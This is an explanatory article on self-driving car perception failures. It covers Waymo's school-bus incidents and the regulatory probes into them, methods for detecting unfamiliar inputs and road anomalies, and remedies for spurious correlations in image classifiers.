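Three things had to go wrong for the car to pass. The software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, although the car had stopped and the view was apparently clear. The remote worker gave a wrong answer. Waymo had also designed the system so that a single "No" was enough to send the car past a vehicle identified as a possible school bus with its lights on. If the car had waited until its sensors showed the arms folded, the wrong answer would have done no harm. But a car that waited for every parked bus would block traffic, which is presumably why Waymo gives remote workers this role.

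The NTSB doesn't report what the worker could see. The answer may have come from a poor picture, a short clip that caught the strobes between flashes, or inattention, and each would need a different remedy.

The incidents differ in what they reveal about each stage:

| Incident | Perception | Decision | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Waymo says the lights and stop sign were out of view | Stopped, then drove around the bus | No role reported |
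| Incidents behind the recall | Registered the bus and began to yield | Put clearing the way above staying stopped, according to Waymo | No role reported |
| Austin, 19 December 2025 | Not known | Slowed without fully stopping | Not known |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, but was unsure whether the signals were active | Acted on the remote worker's answer | Wrongly answered "No" |

This evidence neither proves nor rules out that a detector missed a stop arm because the arm lacks a post or a roadside position. The question about active signals is the strongest hint of a perception problem, but it concerns whether the lights and arms were in use. The system may have detected the octagon without being sure what it meant. The object lists from these encounters would settle the matter, as Uber's logs settled many questions about Tempe. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video that shows perception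 and planning side by side, but the public record doesn't include it.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and plans to issue safety recommendations. It is also looking at other incidents, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days after the East Oltorf Street case.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency also aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

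The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, while the period from the fix to the query includes about 38 weeks of school. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the first period, or 2.2 a week, and the fix cut the rate by nearly three-quarters, to 0.6 a week, the second period would still have about 23 incidents, a majority. Waymo's cars were also driving more miles each week by 2026. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, so a lower rate would not be enough if the same fault caused the later incidents.

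NHTSA marked its total number of incidents as confidential and listed eight citations from Austin, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on an unsigned site whose writers say they read the filing. In the Austin district's count, at most ten of the 24 violations up to mid-January came after 17 November. The majority NHTSA counted therefore probably includes incidents from later months, other cities or Waymo's own monitoring, which found the first known event in September 2025 without a citation.

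Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is possible even if most of the incidents came after the fix, because they could have happened between November and March, or later without leading to a citation. A citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a police force that reviews the footage. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

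The query could end with NHTSA closing the case or pressing Waymo for a new or wider recall. The outcome depends largely on which fault caused the later incidents. If the planning error from the August 2025 release survived the fix, the remedy was inadequate. If the cars failed to recognise active signals, or remote workers gave wrong answers, the recall may have corrected the fault it described but left others that can also cause a car to pass a stopped bus.

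## Can a detector tell that it is seeing something unfamiliar?

The Waymo car in Austin sent a remote worker a query about the school bus because its software had low confidence in its reading of the signals. A detector that is confidently wrong triggers no such query. Researchers have therefore looked for a separate unfamiliarity score that would flag inputs outside what the detector has learned, so that the car could slow down or request help even if the detector's label is wrong. Most of these scores use values that an ordinary trained network already computes, so developers can add them without retraining.

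### Confidence, energy and distance

A classifier's last layer gives each class c a raw score f_c(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(c | x) = e^(f_c(x)) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x))

The simplest unfamiliarity test takes the highest of these probabilities and flags the input if it is low. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Take two images and a network with three classes:

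| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6, 1, 0 | 2, −3, −4 |
| Sum of exponentials | 407.1 | 7.46 |
| Highest probability | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Energy | −6.0 | −2.0 |

Every score for image B is four lower than the matching score for image A. The network detected less evidence for all three classes in image B, but the difference cancels out in the division, so confidence alone can't distinguish the two images.

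The last row shows the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement:

E(x) = −ln Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x))

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score, which is −6.009 + 6 for image A and −2.009 + 2 for image B. Both come to −0.009, so adding the top score cancels the difference in energy between the two images. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR10. A photograph from that collection got a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the network's classes, got a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

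Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of the softmax score reduced the share that passed from 51% to 33%. The ordinary training loss is the same for images A and B, so it doesn't directly require familiar images to have low energy, but Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower their energy anyway.

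A different approach measures distance. Just before the last layer, the network describes the input by a list of numbers, its features z. The Mahalanobis score compares them with the average features μ_c of each class:

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary. Suppose two independent features have variances of 1 and 0.01. An input one unit from the class average on the first feature gets a distance of 1, while an input one unit away on the second gets 100. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a simpler version that uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

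### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores reflect how uncertain the network is about which known label to choose, and distance scores reflect whether the input's features are unusual. Training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't need. The researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance.

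Uncertainty can also be high for familiar inputs. ImageNet photographs of several known objects got uncertain labels, and a person pushing a bicycle might too. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the output layer failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at the usual 95% threshold.

Larger networks and more training data help, but slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained specifically to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones by their features could not do so for some unfamiliar images. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar images that turn up later. In one test, researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not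 hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Training on outliers can work very well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network to assign high energy to a large collection of outside images, which cut the share of unfamiliar images it accepted as familiar to 3.3%. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that a related method, which trains the network to be uncertain about outside images, lowered accuracy on familiar classes in altered conditions by over 10%. A car trained this way might get better at flagging strange objects but worse at recognizing pedestrians in snow. Li, Lu and colleagues used small images and a different training objective from Liu's, so the accuracy drop may not be the same size in a car or with Liu's method.

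Even a perfect test for unfamiliarity would miss errors on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a test by using the correct label, familiar or unfamiliar, for each image. They combined 27 test sets with two networks and counted how many of the networks' mistakes the test would have caught. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the test missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most cases. The test did worse when the unfamiliar images showed known classes in altered conditions.

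The 7% probably understates the problem on the road, because these tests contain a large share of unfamiliar images. One of the networks was 93.7% accurate on familiar images, so it would make 63 errors on 1,000 of them. If 1,000 images of new classes were added, the network would get them all wrong, and a perfect unfamiliarity test would catch 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94%. If only 10 such images were added, the test would catch 10 of 73 errors, or 14%.

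A test that caught every unfamiliar image would also reject some correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened the familiar images, the same network was still right about 80% of the time. They propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, whatever their cause. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding a model's failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing both abilities together, since a deployed system encounters both kinds of input.

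### When there is nothing to score

A classifier always produces an output to score, but a detector may report nothing. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, point out that the usual benchmark for detectors leaves out these cases. It runs a detector on images that contain no known classes, treats every detection as an error, and measures how well a score identifies those errors. If the detector ignores a camel and labels a rock as a car, only the "car" counts. A Faster R-CNN trained on the BDD100K street images detected nothing in 59% of the images in one test set, so those images had no effect on the result.

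Training against artificial outliers barely changed that. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this method beat a rival by 12.76% on the benchmark's error rate for BDD100K detectors. But Montoya and colleagues found that it still left 54% of those images without a detection.

Researchers removed images containing known objects from the test sets and measured how many of the labelled unknown objects the systems found. They tested several detector designs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of known objects. On average, the systems correctly flagged about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known ones, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. They flagged about 3% of the least similar objects with most scoring methods, and 9% with methods based on the detector's internal features.

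The detector usually ignored objects unlike anything in training, so these were the hardest to find. In *ContextShift*, candidate detections also disappeared when known objects appeared in unsuitable scenes. If the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, an unfamiliarity score cannot recover the missed detection.

### Finding strange objects on the road

Segmentation gives every pixel or lidar point a class and a score, so an object can't go unscored for lack of a box. Most road-anomaly benchmarks use it. Unlike the rates above, the rates below give the share of *normal* pixels or points that a method wrongly flags as anomalous when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous ones.

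*OoDDINO* (2025) compares several methods on Fishyscapes, a benchmark with two parts. Static has objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs, while Lost and Found has real objects that researchers placed on roads.

| Method | Static | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 23.31% | 10.36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.70% | 11.24% |
| OoDDINO | 0.27% | 0.06% |

Its table doesn't state the detection rate, but 95% is standard in this field. Two methods use models trained on images and text together. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3% on Static, using a validation set of only 30 images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89% on another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose anomaly test set has 100 photographs from the web.

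These are large improvements, but a rate per pixel doesn't measure how often a car would brake for nothing. In an image of two million pixels, 2.3% is about 46,000 wrongly flagged pixels and 0.06% is about 1,200. Those 1,200 could be harmless specks around the edges of buildings or form one phantom object in the lane. Large objects also contribute most of the anomalous pixels, so a method can find 95% of these pixels and still miss a small object completely.

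Results with lidar are much worse. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded 70 drives past objects such as chairs, buckets and a computer monitor, nearly all of which they had placed on the road themselves. They trained segmentation models on ordinary street scans and tested five ways of scoring each point:

| Method | Normal points flagged | Objects found |
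|---|---|---|
| Three models compared (ensemble) | 58% | 17% |
| Extra class for unlabelled things | 79% | 18% |
| Highest raw score | 81% | 26% |
| Random variation within one model | 82% | 2% |
| Points that no predicted object claims | 100% | 24% |

The last column comes from a separate test, which required the predicted object to overlap the real one by at least half. A scan has around 100,000 points, and a few dozen of them belong to an anomaly. A detector that flagged 58% of the rest would treat most of the street as an obstacle.

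The task is hard partly because the objects are small. They were typically under a metre tall and returned fewer than 50 points on average. But the models also confidently mislabelled large objects, such as a chair on the road that they classified as a vehicle. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that a familiar setting often leads a model to assign a familiar label.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto report better results on the same data in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). Their network learns a typical feature vector for each known class and scores each point partly by how poorly it matches the nearest vector. They also criticise the dataset for having simple scenes, few anomalies and a sensor with much finer resolution than those used to collect most training data. The change of sensor may therefore partly explain the poor results above.

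### A familiar person in an unfamiliar place

In these benchmarks, an anomaly is a kind of object that is absent from the training data. A pedestrian is a known class, so a person in the middle of the road counts as normal, and a method that flagged the person would lose points for a false alarm. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether a method can recognize a person away from a crosswalk as unusual.

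The scores may not help either. In the invented crosswalk data, the network gave all 24 dim shapes away from a crosswalk the same output, 0.79 for "something else", although five were people. Any confidence threshold would flag either all 24 or none, so it couldn't pick out the five people. A distance score could do better if the features still differed between people and bins, but it might also pass a person whose features resemble those of a bin.

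A score for unusual *combinations* of object and place might flag a stop sign on a bus or a person beside a motorway, but many such combinations are harmless, and a car that already recognises the person doesn't need the warning. For someone crossing midblock, correct detection is more useful than a warning that the scene is strange. Li, Lu and colleagues make the related point that developers usually want a network to give the same label when conditions change, which removes the difference that an alarm based on its output would need.

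### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A lidar system can detect that something occupies the road without identifying it. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a research car that does this alongside a neural network that detects objects from a fixed set of classes. A conventional procedure removes the lidar points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into clusters. If a cluster matches one of the network's detections, it takes that label. Otherwise the software labels it an "unknown object" and tracks it from scan to scan.

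This procedure doesn't learn from labelled pedestrians, so it doesn't learn to associate them with crosswalks. It can register a midblock pedestrian, a wheelchair user or a fallen chair as long as the object stands out from the ground and returns enough points. However, Nekrasov and colleagues warn that removing the ground is sensitive to the chosen settings and loses many smaller objects. The procedure also can't detect a person hidden behind a van, because that person returns no points.

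Radar can also detect an object without classifying it, and it works in the dark. It measures an object's speed along the line of sight, which helps much more with a car ahead than with a person crossing. A person walking straight across the car's path has almost no speed of their own in that direction, so the radar measures nearly the same closing speed as for a parked car or a metal plate in the road. If engineers filter out stationary returns to reduce false alarms, they may also filter out this person.

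Detecting an obstacle is useful only if the later stages of the software respond to it properly. Uber's software detected Herzberg but treated her as stationary whenever it labelled her "other". Even if the software keeps an unknown object's measured speed, the speed doesn't show what a person will do next. A person waiting at the kerb and a litter bin are both motionless clusters of similar height, but the person may step into the road.

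Stop signs show this limit even more clearly. A system that only detects obstacles registers a stop sign as a thin object beside the lane that the car can pass without touching. The car can also pass a school bus stopped in the opposite lane with its stop arm out without touching it. In both cases, the car has to recognise the sign or the bus's signals, because measurements of occupied space don't show that it must stop.

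### Braking for nothing

Exhaust, spray and a drifting plastic bag can all return lidar points, and a steep rise in the road can look like an obstacle if the software misjudges the ground. Suppose that in 10,000 kilometres a car registers eleven unknown objects in its lane, and only one is solid. If the car brakes hard for all of them, it makes ten needless emergency stops, each risking a rear-end collision, but if it ignores them all, it hits the solid one.

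More scans would help tell them apart, since a puff of exhaust soon changes shape, but the longer the car waits, the harder it must eventually brake. The table assumes a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) that first registers a motionless object 80 metres ahead.

| Time spent observing | Distance left | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 second | 60 m | 3.3 m/s² |
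| 2 seconds | 40 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 seconds | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² |

The car can slow gently as soon as it registers an object, instead of either making an emergency stop or doing nothing. It can then brake harder if the object persists. Slowing gently does little harm if the object turns out to be exhaust. This works only when the sensors register the object early. A small object 80 metres away may return too few points to form a cluster, and by the time it returns enough, the car may have to choose between braking hard and not braking.

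## What reduces these failures, and by how much?

Obstacle detection can't replace recognition of a stop arm, and improving recognition usually means changing the training images or the training method. Researchers have tested the main remedies mostly on image classifiers, with gains ranging from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Most of these remedies require someone to know, or at least suspect, which feature is misleading the model.

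### Collecting the exceptions

The most direct remedy is to add images in which the correlation fails, such as pedestrians away from crosswalks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much this can help on Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water. The two bird types and two backgrounds form four groups. In the standard training set, 4,555 birds have the matching background and 240 don't, including 56 waterbirds on land.

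The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on each of three mixes of images. They also tested each network on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |

The first few exceptions helped most. Raising their share from zero to 5% increased worst-group accuracy by 35 points, and raising it from 5% to 50% added 18 more. This is close to the best case for targeted collection, because the researchers could paste images together in any mix they wanted. A developer who needs examples of children crossing midblock at night has to find them, stage the scene or simulate it.

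Waymo's session with seven school buses in Austin was a small example of targeted data collection. Measuring the benefit of such a session would require comparing how often the old and new detectors find active stop arms on buses that were in neither detector's training data. The comparison would be more convincing if the company didn't choose the buses. Gains from simulated scenes need the same check on real recordings, because a simulator contains only the variations its makers thought of.

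### Making exceptions by editing images

Developers can also create exceptions from photographs they already have. Shetty and colleagues tried this in 2018 with the classifier that, in 34% of cases, scored a picture without the object above one that still contained it. Adding training images with one random object erased lowered the rate only to 32%. It fell to 25% when the researchers also penalised this mistake directly:

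penalty = max(0, score with the object erased − lowest score with another object erased)

The penalty is zero when the classifier ranks the pictures correctly. With the penalty, the failure rate for computer mice fell from 95% to 36%. But the penalty trains the network to follow the same rule that the test checks, so the improvement may not carry over to other situations. On real photographs of objects in unusual situations, average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.52 with the penalty and to 0.54 with random erasing alone.

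The segmentation network improved modestly. In images without cars, the overlap between its predicted sidewalk and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while in images with cars it fell from 0.67 to 0.65. Erasing objects at random lowered the network's overall score from 0.377 to 0.320, because it sometimes removed objects too large to replace convincingly. Choosing objects more selectively raised the score from 0.377 to 0.385.

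Zlotnikov and colleagues used edited images to train a detector, which is closer to what a car uses. They retrained YOLO26 on about 118,000 COCO photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, with a different kind of edit for each version. On 990 ordinary photographs, these versions missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a version trained without edited images. The version trained on images with natural backgrounds swapped in missed 18% fewer.

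Even enlarging the objects reduced misses, so these gains may not come from separating objects from their backgrounds. The versions also produced 22% to 36% more detections, and the results for ordinary photographs don't show how many of these were false alarms. The researchers trained each version only once.

Training with swapped backgrounds produced only a small gain on swapped backgrounds, the more relevant test. The relative score, where 1 means that a detector does as well on edited images as on the originals, rose from 0.346 to 0.385. The paper also reports an 11.3-point improvement on kinds of edit not used in training, but the comparison is uneven because it sets an average over four kinds of edit against a baseline average over five, including the hardest. Over the same four, the score rises from 0.872 to 0.880, less than one point.

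### Training for the worst group

If the training data already include some exceptions, a developer can give them more weight. Instead of minimising the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, looks for the parameters θ that make the largest group loss L_g as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

In the invented set of 10,000 pedestrians, a small improvement on the crosswalks lowered the average loss more than a large one midblock. Under the new objective, only the midblock group counts at first, because its loss is larger. Raising the midblock probability from 15% to 60% cuts the objective from 1.90 to 0.51, and the crosswalk improvement doesn't change it.

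Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimizing the loss on the worst-performing group fails on its own for large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, and still do badly on new examples from the rare group. The method worked once they limited the fit, either with a stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

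The objective requires a group label for each training example. For pedestrians, someone might choose the groups "on a crosswalk" and "midblock" and would then have to label every person. If the detector mainly misses people beside parked vans, these labels might not help, because both groups could contain such people.

### Retraining only the last layer

The grey-background results for Waterbirds suggest an approach that takes less work. Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised about 94% of the birds in its worst group once the background was removed, so it had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's raw score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, much as the evidence adds up in the crosswalk example.

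They therefore kept the trained network and replaced only its last layer, which weighs the features to produce class scores. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The background doesn't predict the bird in that set, so a large weight on the background doesn't help. Retraining one layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large image collections.

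| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Average accuracy here weights each group by its share of the training data. With that weighting, last-layer retraining triples the errors, from about 190 to 580 per 10,000 images, because the network no longer relies on a cue that is usually right. A developer would have to decide whether finding more people midblock is worth more mistakes elsewhere. Where exceptions to the cue are common, average accuracy can rise instead.

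Last-layer retraining can't use features that the earlier layers never learned. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, the true cue was a photograph of a car or truck, but a simple digit also predicted the label in every training image, and the retrained layer couldn't recover the true cue well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

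### When the training data contain no exceptions

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need examples that break the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested the case where none are available. Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, fills the hole each object leaves, and pastes objects onto other images' backgrounds. For Waterbirds, people had to mark the patches containing the bird in only 287 images.

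The table lists worst-group accuracy first, then average accuracy. The average counts every test image equally, and exceptions are much more common in the test set than in training.

| Method | Training data with exceptions | Training data without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9%, 93.6% | 33.4%, 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2%, 94.8% | 27.6%, 65.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7%, 94.3% | 15.1%, 60.1% |
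| AutoBackSwap | About 93%, 95.0% | 92.2%, 95.1% |

When the training data contained no exceptions, the two reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training. Even with exceptions, Group DRO scored nine points lower here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' table. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while the earlier results came from tuning with group labels.

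The researchers also created a synthetic benchmark with sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. Each type of vehicle appears in two kinds of scene during training and in the other two during testing. For example, a network that has seen sedans only in cities and on highways might label a sedan on a dirt track as a pickup. Accuracy in the worst group was 9.5% with ordinary training, 4.8% with Group DRO and 9.2% with last-layer retraining. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%, or 90.1% when it used exact outlines of the vehicles.

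These gains are probably near the upper end of what to expect, because Roder and Schweighofer designed the vehicle benchmark themselves and the Waterbirds test images are pasted composites, like the ones AutoBackSwap trains on. On Spawrious, an existing set of computer-generated images of dogs in six kinds of scene, the worst-group gain over ordinary training ranged from zero to 38 points.

The detector in *ContextShift* gained even less, although its test images were also composites. It had to locate and classify objects from 80 classes, and only about 9% of its training images were edited. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the main cause of the difference in gains.

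Background swapping would be fairly easy to try on street data, where people have usually already drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The boxes would need to contain the whole pedestrian, because worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the patch labels left parts of the birds in the background. Including some background with the bird did little harm. AutoBackSwap also doesn't check whether a placement makes sense, so it could put a pedestrian halfway up a wall.

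More general image edits can make these failures worse. Roder and Schweighofer tried a standard combination of blending images, pasting patches between them and changing their colours. When the training data contained no exceptions, this combination lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 33.4% to 15.9%.

### Weight decay and input noise

Some remedies don't require anyone to identify the misleading feature. Yang and colleagues tested several on networks that had learned an association from 1 to 100 marked images. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, and input noise adds random variation to the pixels. At a suitable strength, both weakened the association without fully removing it. They also raised accuracy on marked test images, with little loss on ordinary ones. Limiting the size of the gradient at each training step did not help without also reducing accuracy on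 ordinary images.

In the linear model, noise helps by lowering the spurious feature's signal-to-noise ratio, R. If one example in 1,000 contains the feature, reducing R from 10,000 to 100 cuts the part of the formula that depends on it from 0.91 to 0.09. But noise also obscures the object, which matters most for a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

Weight decay discourages the network from relying on any feature that appears in only a few images, whether the feature is misleading or useful. If the training set contains ten images of road flares and ten of stop arms, a developer would like the network to ignore the flares and learn as much as possible from the stop arms, but weight decay discourages it from relying on either.

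### Classifying the object with and without its surroundings

All the remedies so far try to make a network rely less on context, which can lower accuracy where context is useful. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to keep both sources of evidence. Their system first locates objects without naming them. It then classifies the cropped object and the full image separately and accepts the crop's answer if

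w · p(crop) > w₁ · p(full image)

Here p is the confidence of each answer, w measures how much the cropped region looks like an object, and w₁ is the highest w in the image. If the crop's w equals w₁, the two cancel, and the system chooses the answer with the higher confidence. In one example, the classifier labels the full image "tennis ball" with 89% confidence and the crop "apple" with 99%, so the system correctly answers "apple".

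On a corrected version of Waterbirds, whose results aren't directly comparable with those above, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for full images, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for the combination. None of the three required group labels. Crops alone did worse on ordinary photographs. The ImageNet accuracy of SigLIP2, a large model trained on images and text, was 82.1% with full images, 77.2% with crops and 82.4% with the combination.

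The combination can fail when the full-image classifier is confidently wrong. A different classifier, trained on Spawrious, scored 38% on full images and 94% on crops, but the combination scored only 83%. The system also has to find the object before it can crop it. In *ContextShift*, detectors often produced no candidate for an object in an unsuitable scene. A locator that doesn't need to classify the object might do better, but if it also misses the pedestrian, the system has only the full image.

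### Models trained on images and text

Recent tests only partly support the idea that a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures might rely less on any one background because it has probably seen most objects in many settings. Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2 on photographs of animals against common and rare backgrounds. It recognised 92.0% on the common backgrounds and 82.4% on the rare ones, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. A smaller network trained only on ImageNet scored 87.3% and 71.6%, a gap of 15.7 points.

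The background may not explain most of SigLIP2's gap between the common and rare sets. Cropping the images to the animals reduced the gap only from 9.5 to 7.9 points, with the model scoring 91.0% on the common set and 83.0% on the rare one. Background left in the crops may account for some of the remaining gap, but the animals in the rare set may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose or distance.

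Roder and Schweighofer tested three other large models on Waterbirds without training them on its images. Accuracy in the worst group was 38.0% for SAM3, 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL. All three did worse than the small network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds images that included a few exceptions to the usual match between bird and background. Even Qwen3-VL's score depended on someone identifying the background as misleading, because the researchers had instructed the model to ignore it, and accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction.

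The large models did much better on the dogs. CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 80% to 92%, and it beat every specially trained network in three of the six test settings. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the models' training data and the lack of strong links between breeds and backgrounds.

If that is right, size alone doesn't remove shortcuts, and a model's performance on rare road scenes depends on how well its training images cover them. Stop arms seen at an angle from an approaching car are presumably much less common online than dogs. Tests on birds and dogs don't measure how well these models would recognise a stop arm or a pedestrian among road flares.

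### Who names the misleading feature?

Every remedy requires some information in advance, and that information limits which failures it can correct. The last column applies this to road scenes. Its entries are inferences from how each method works, because none of these experiments involved training a detector for driving.

| Remedy | What someone has to supply | What it would probably leave uncorrected |
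|---|---|---|
| Collecting exceptions | A description of the missing scenes | Scenes that nobody thought of |
| Erasing objects | Outlines of the surrounding objects | Reliance on things nobody outlined, such as painted stripes |
| Swapping backgrounds | Outlines of the main objects | Reliance on features of the object itself, such as clothing |
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training data | Weaknesses that cut across the groups |
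| Last-layer retraining | A small set with balanced groups | Features that the network never learned |
| Weight decay and input noise | Only a suitable strength | Some of the association, even for rare features |
| Combining crop and full image | A system that locates objects | Objects it fails to locate |

Background swapping requires less knowledge of a failure's cause than most remedies do. A developer who suspects that pedestrians' surroundings are misleading the detector doesn't have to know whether the problem is the crosswalk, the pavement or a traffic light. But swapping backgrounds wouldn't help with reflective strips, because the strips stay on the person.

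Some methods try to find the groups automatically. One trains a first network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, since these are likely to be the exceptions. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, against 74.9% for ordinary training. It still needed group labels for the validation images to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this field use such labels at least for tuning.

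Searching for errors also works only if the available images include some that the network gets wrong. If every stop sign in a developer's data stands on a post, the search will not reveal that a network relies on the post. Someone has to think of testing the stop signs on school buses, or wait for a car to encounter one on the road.
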